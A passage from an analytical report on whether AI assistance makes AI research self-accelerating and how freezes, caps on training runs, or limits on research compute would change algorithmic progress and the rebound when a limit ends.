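In reality, more capable AI also earns money, which buys more chips and data. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) worked out when several such feedback loops together produce self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition uses a matrix, a table with a row and a column for each stock that accumulates, such as algorithms, chips and data. Each entry is the percentage rise in yearly additions to one stock when another stock rises by 1%. Progress accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the loops, exceeds 1.

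In an invented example with two stocks, algorithmic efficiency and compute, a 1% rise in efficiency raises yearly additions to efficiency by 0.8% and to compute by 0.3%. A 1% rise in compute raises yearly additions to compute by 0.6% and to efficiency by 0.3%. Neither stock could sustain its percentage growth alone, because a 1% rise in it would have to raise its own yearly additions by at least 1%. When both stocks grow, the matrix of these four effects has a largest eigenvalue of 1.02, which is above 1, so percentage growth accelerates. If compute is frozen, only the 0.8% effect of efficiency on itself remains, and the percentage growth of efficiency slows.

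Under a freeze, algorithms have to sustain the acceleration almost alone, although developers could still buy data from human experts. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the remaining feedback loop by multiplying the return to research, the gain in research effort from more capable AI, and the gain in capability from better algorithms. They set the return at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Raising effective compute by a factor of 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index, so acceleration requires each additional point to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or 15%.

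For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said AI had made them four times as productive. In early 2025, the benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero, and Claude models had since gained about 16 points on the index. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at 9% a point, which is below the threshold. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Labour is also only one input to research, so total research effort must have risen less than labour productivity.

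But the comparison depends on the return to research. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, the return would be 2.1 and the threshold only 7%, which the 9% gain would exceed. If staff had become only twice as productive, the gain would be 4% a point, below even the lower threshold. The gain may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points wouldn't show. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would have been 17% a point. So the calculation can't rule out that the loop has recently become self-sustaining, and Cunningham and colleagues expect it to keep getting stronger.

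Two months later, METR published the closest outside look at the question so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, staffing and training compute. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Including models from other laboratories lowered the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

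Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation is weak evidence about a compute freeze, because Anthropic's compute was growing. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but that leaves experiment compute as a possible cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that counting this lowers AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

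Tadepalli models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, doubling both inputs doubles the pace, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 1.46. Anthropic would have needed 3.5 times as much research labour to double the pace at constant compute. A freeze would therefore have removed a good part of the measured acceleration, but not all.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. It attributed the above-trend score of a new Gemini model to more compute and organisational investment. A month later, its new head gave a different explanation. The headline of DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) credits Gemini's recovery to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors. The two accounts may concern different models or use different definitions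 of a speed-up, and neither addresses progress under constant compute.

### Capping only the largest run

A government that wanted to slow AI might cap the size of training runs but let laboratories keep adding chips for experiments and AI researchers. The models disagree about such a cap more sharply than about a complete freeze:

| Model | Only the largest run stops growing | All compute stops growing |
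|---|---|---|
| Fixed pool | Algorithms keep improving as long as research effort grows. | Progress slows as a power of time, unless AI researchers bring a return above 1. |
| Recombination | Progress speeds up with the number of tests if the hit rate holds. | Progress continues at a steady rate if the hit rate holds. |
| Compute gates | Progress stops once researchers have found what works below the cap, and more tests bring this forward. | Progress stops at the same point but later. |

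In the 20-component example, suppose the cap allows no new components from larger runs, but the number of tests grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock of chips does. A closed pool then runs out after 1.4 years instead of 3.8. If successes become components and the hit rate stays constant, efficiency rises about 44-fold in two years, compared with 2.5-fold under a complete freeze.

One proposed international agreement, which Forethought's notes discuss, would limit training runs to 10²⁴ operations. Algorithmic progress would weaken this cap. According to the proposal, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by two thirds a year, so it also recommends restricting algorithm research. How soon could a run at the cap match a run of 10²⁶ operations that used the methods available when the cap began?

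| Annual improvement at the capped scale | Basis | Years to make up a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | Ho's guess for all of training | 2 |
| 3-fold | Standard estimate for pretraining | 4.2 |
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han's small runs, data and recipes | 10 |
| 1.3-fold | Gundlach and colleagues' curves at 10¹⁶ operations | 17 |

Forethought argues that scale-dependent gains make a cap more effective than people assumed, so the case for restricting research is weaker. This is right for pretraining methods. But the two slowest rates in the table leave out reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress, and the slowest also leaves out better data. Reinforcement learning and better data may both continue to improve capped models. The cap could then lose most of its effect within a few years unless governments lowered it over time or also limited research.

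Limits on research also raise problems, since a government would have to monitor ideas and small experiments. Forethought expects them to work especially badly if training runs keep growing, because larger runs would make scale-dependent methods so obviously useful that laboratories would struggle not to find them. The proposal *AI 2040* would let runs grow from 10²⁶ operations to 10³² by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress.

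Tadepalli's analysis supports a third option, limiting the compute available for research. This would restrict experiments as well as large runs, and nobody would have to decide which ideas to allow. In both the fixed-pool and the recombinant model, it would slow algorithmic progress more than a cap on large runs alone. It would also affect far more computing, including many small experiments that are hard to distinguish from ordinary commercial use.

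### What happens when a freeze ends

If a limit on compute holds back progress, that progress may come later, all at once. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extreme cases, in which laboratories either catch up to where they would have been without the limit or resume at the old rate and stay permanently behind by the length of the pause. AI Impacts expects something in between.

How quickly training runs could grow after a limit ended depends heavily on the type of limit. If only the largest run were capped for three years, the world would have about 36 times as many AI chips by the end. A laboratory that kept its share of them could train a model with about 36 times as much compute as soon as the cap ended. After a freeze on all compute, the laboratory would have to wait for new chips to be made, and factories might need years to restore their output.

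Algorithms could add to the jump. If researchers had already discovered methods that work only above the cap, these would take effect with the first large run. In the formula with min(*A*, *T*), a 36-fold rise in compute could raise capability almost 1,300-fold if algorithms had improved enough in the meantime. If researchers could not recognise such methods in small runs, they would still have to find them once large runs resumed. In the 20-component example, a sudden thousandfold rise in compute makes 306 new pairs available. Together they give a 16-fold gain, but testing them at the old rate takes six years.

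AI Impacts gives further reasons to doubt a full catch-up. Developers learn from each large run how to do the next one, so a run of 10²⁸ operations goes better if they completed one of 10²⁷ the year before. During a pause, they would also miss out on the revenue, investment and new staff that better models bring. A useful test would be to estimate how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained with the same compute in 2018 would have been. If it would have been much weaker, laboratories cannot return to the old trend just by buying more compute.

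The danger of a jump depends on whether the compute limit ends suddenly. Courts could strike it down, a government could let it expire, or fear of a foreign rival could lead to its repeal. AI Impacts therefore advises governments that set a limit to plan from the start for how it will end, for example by raising the limit gradually or replacing it with safety tests for large training runs.
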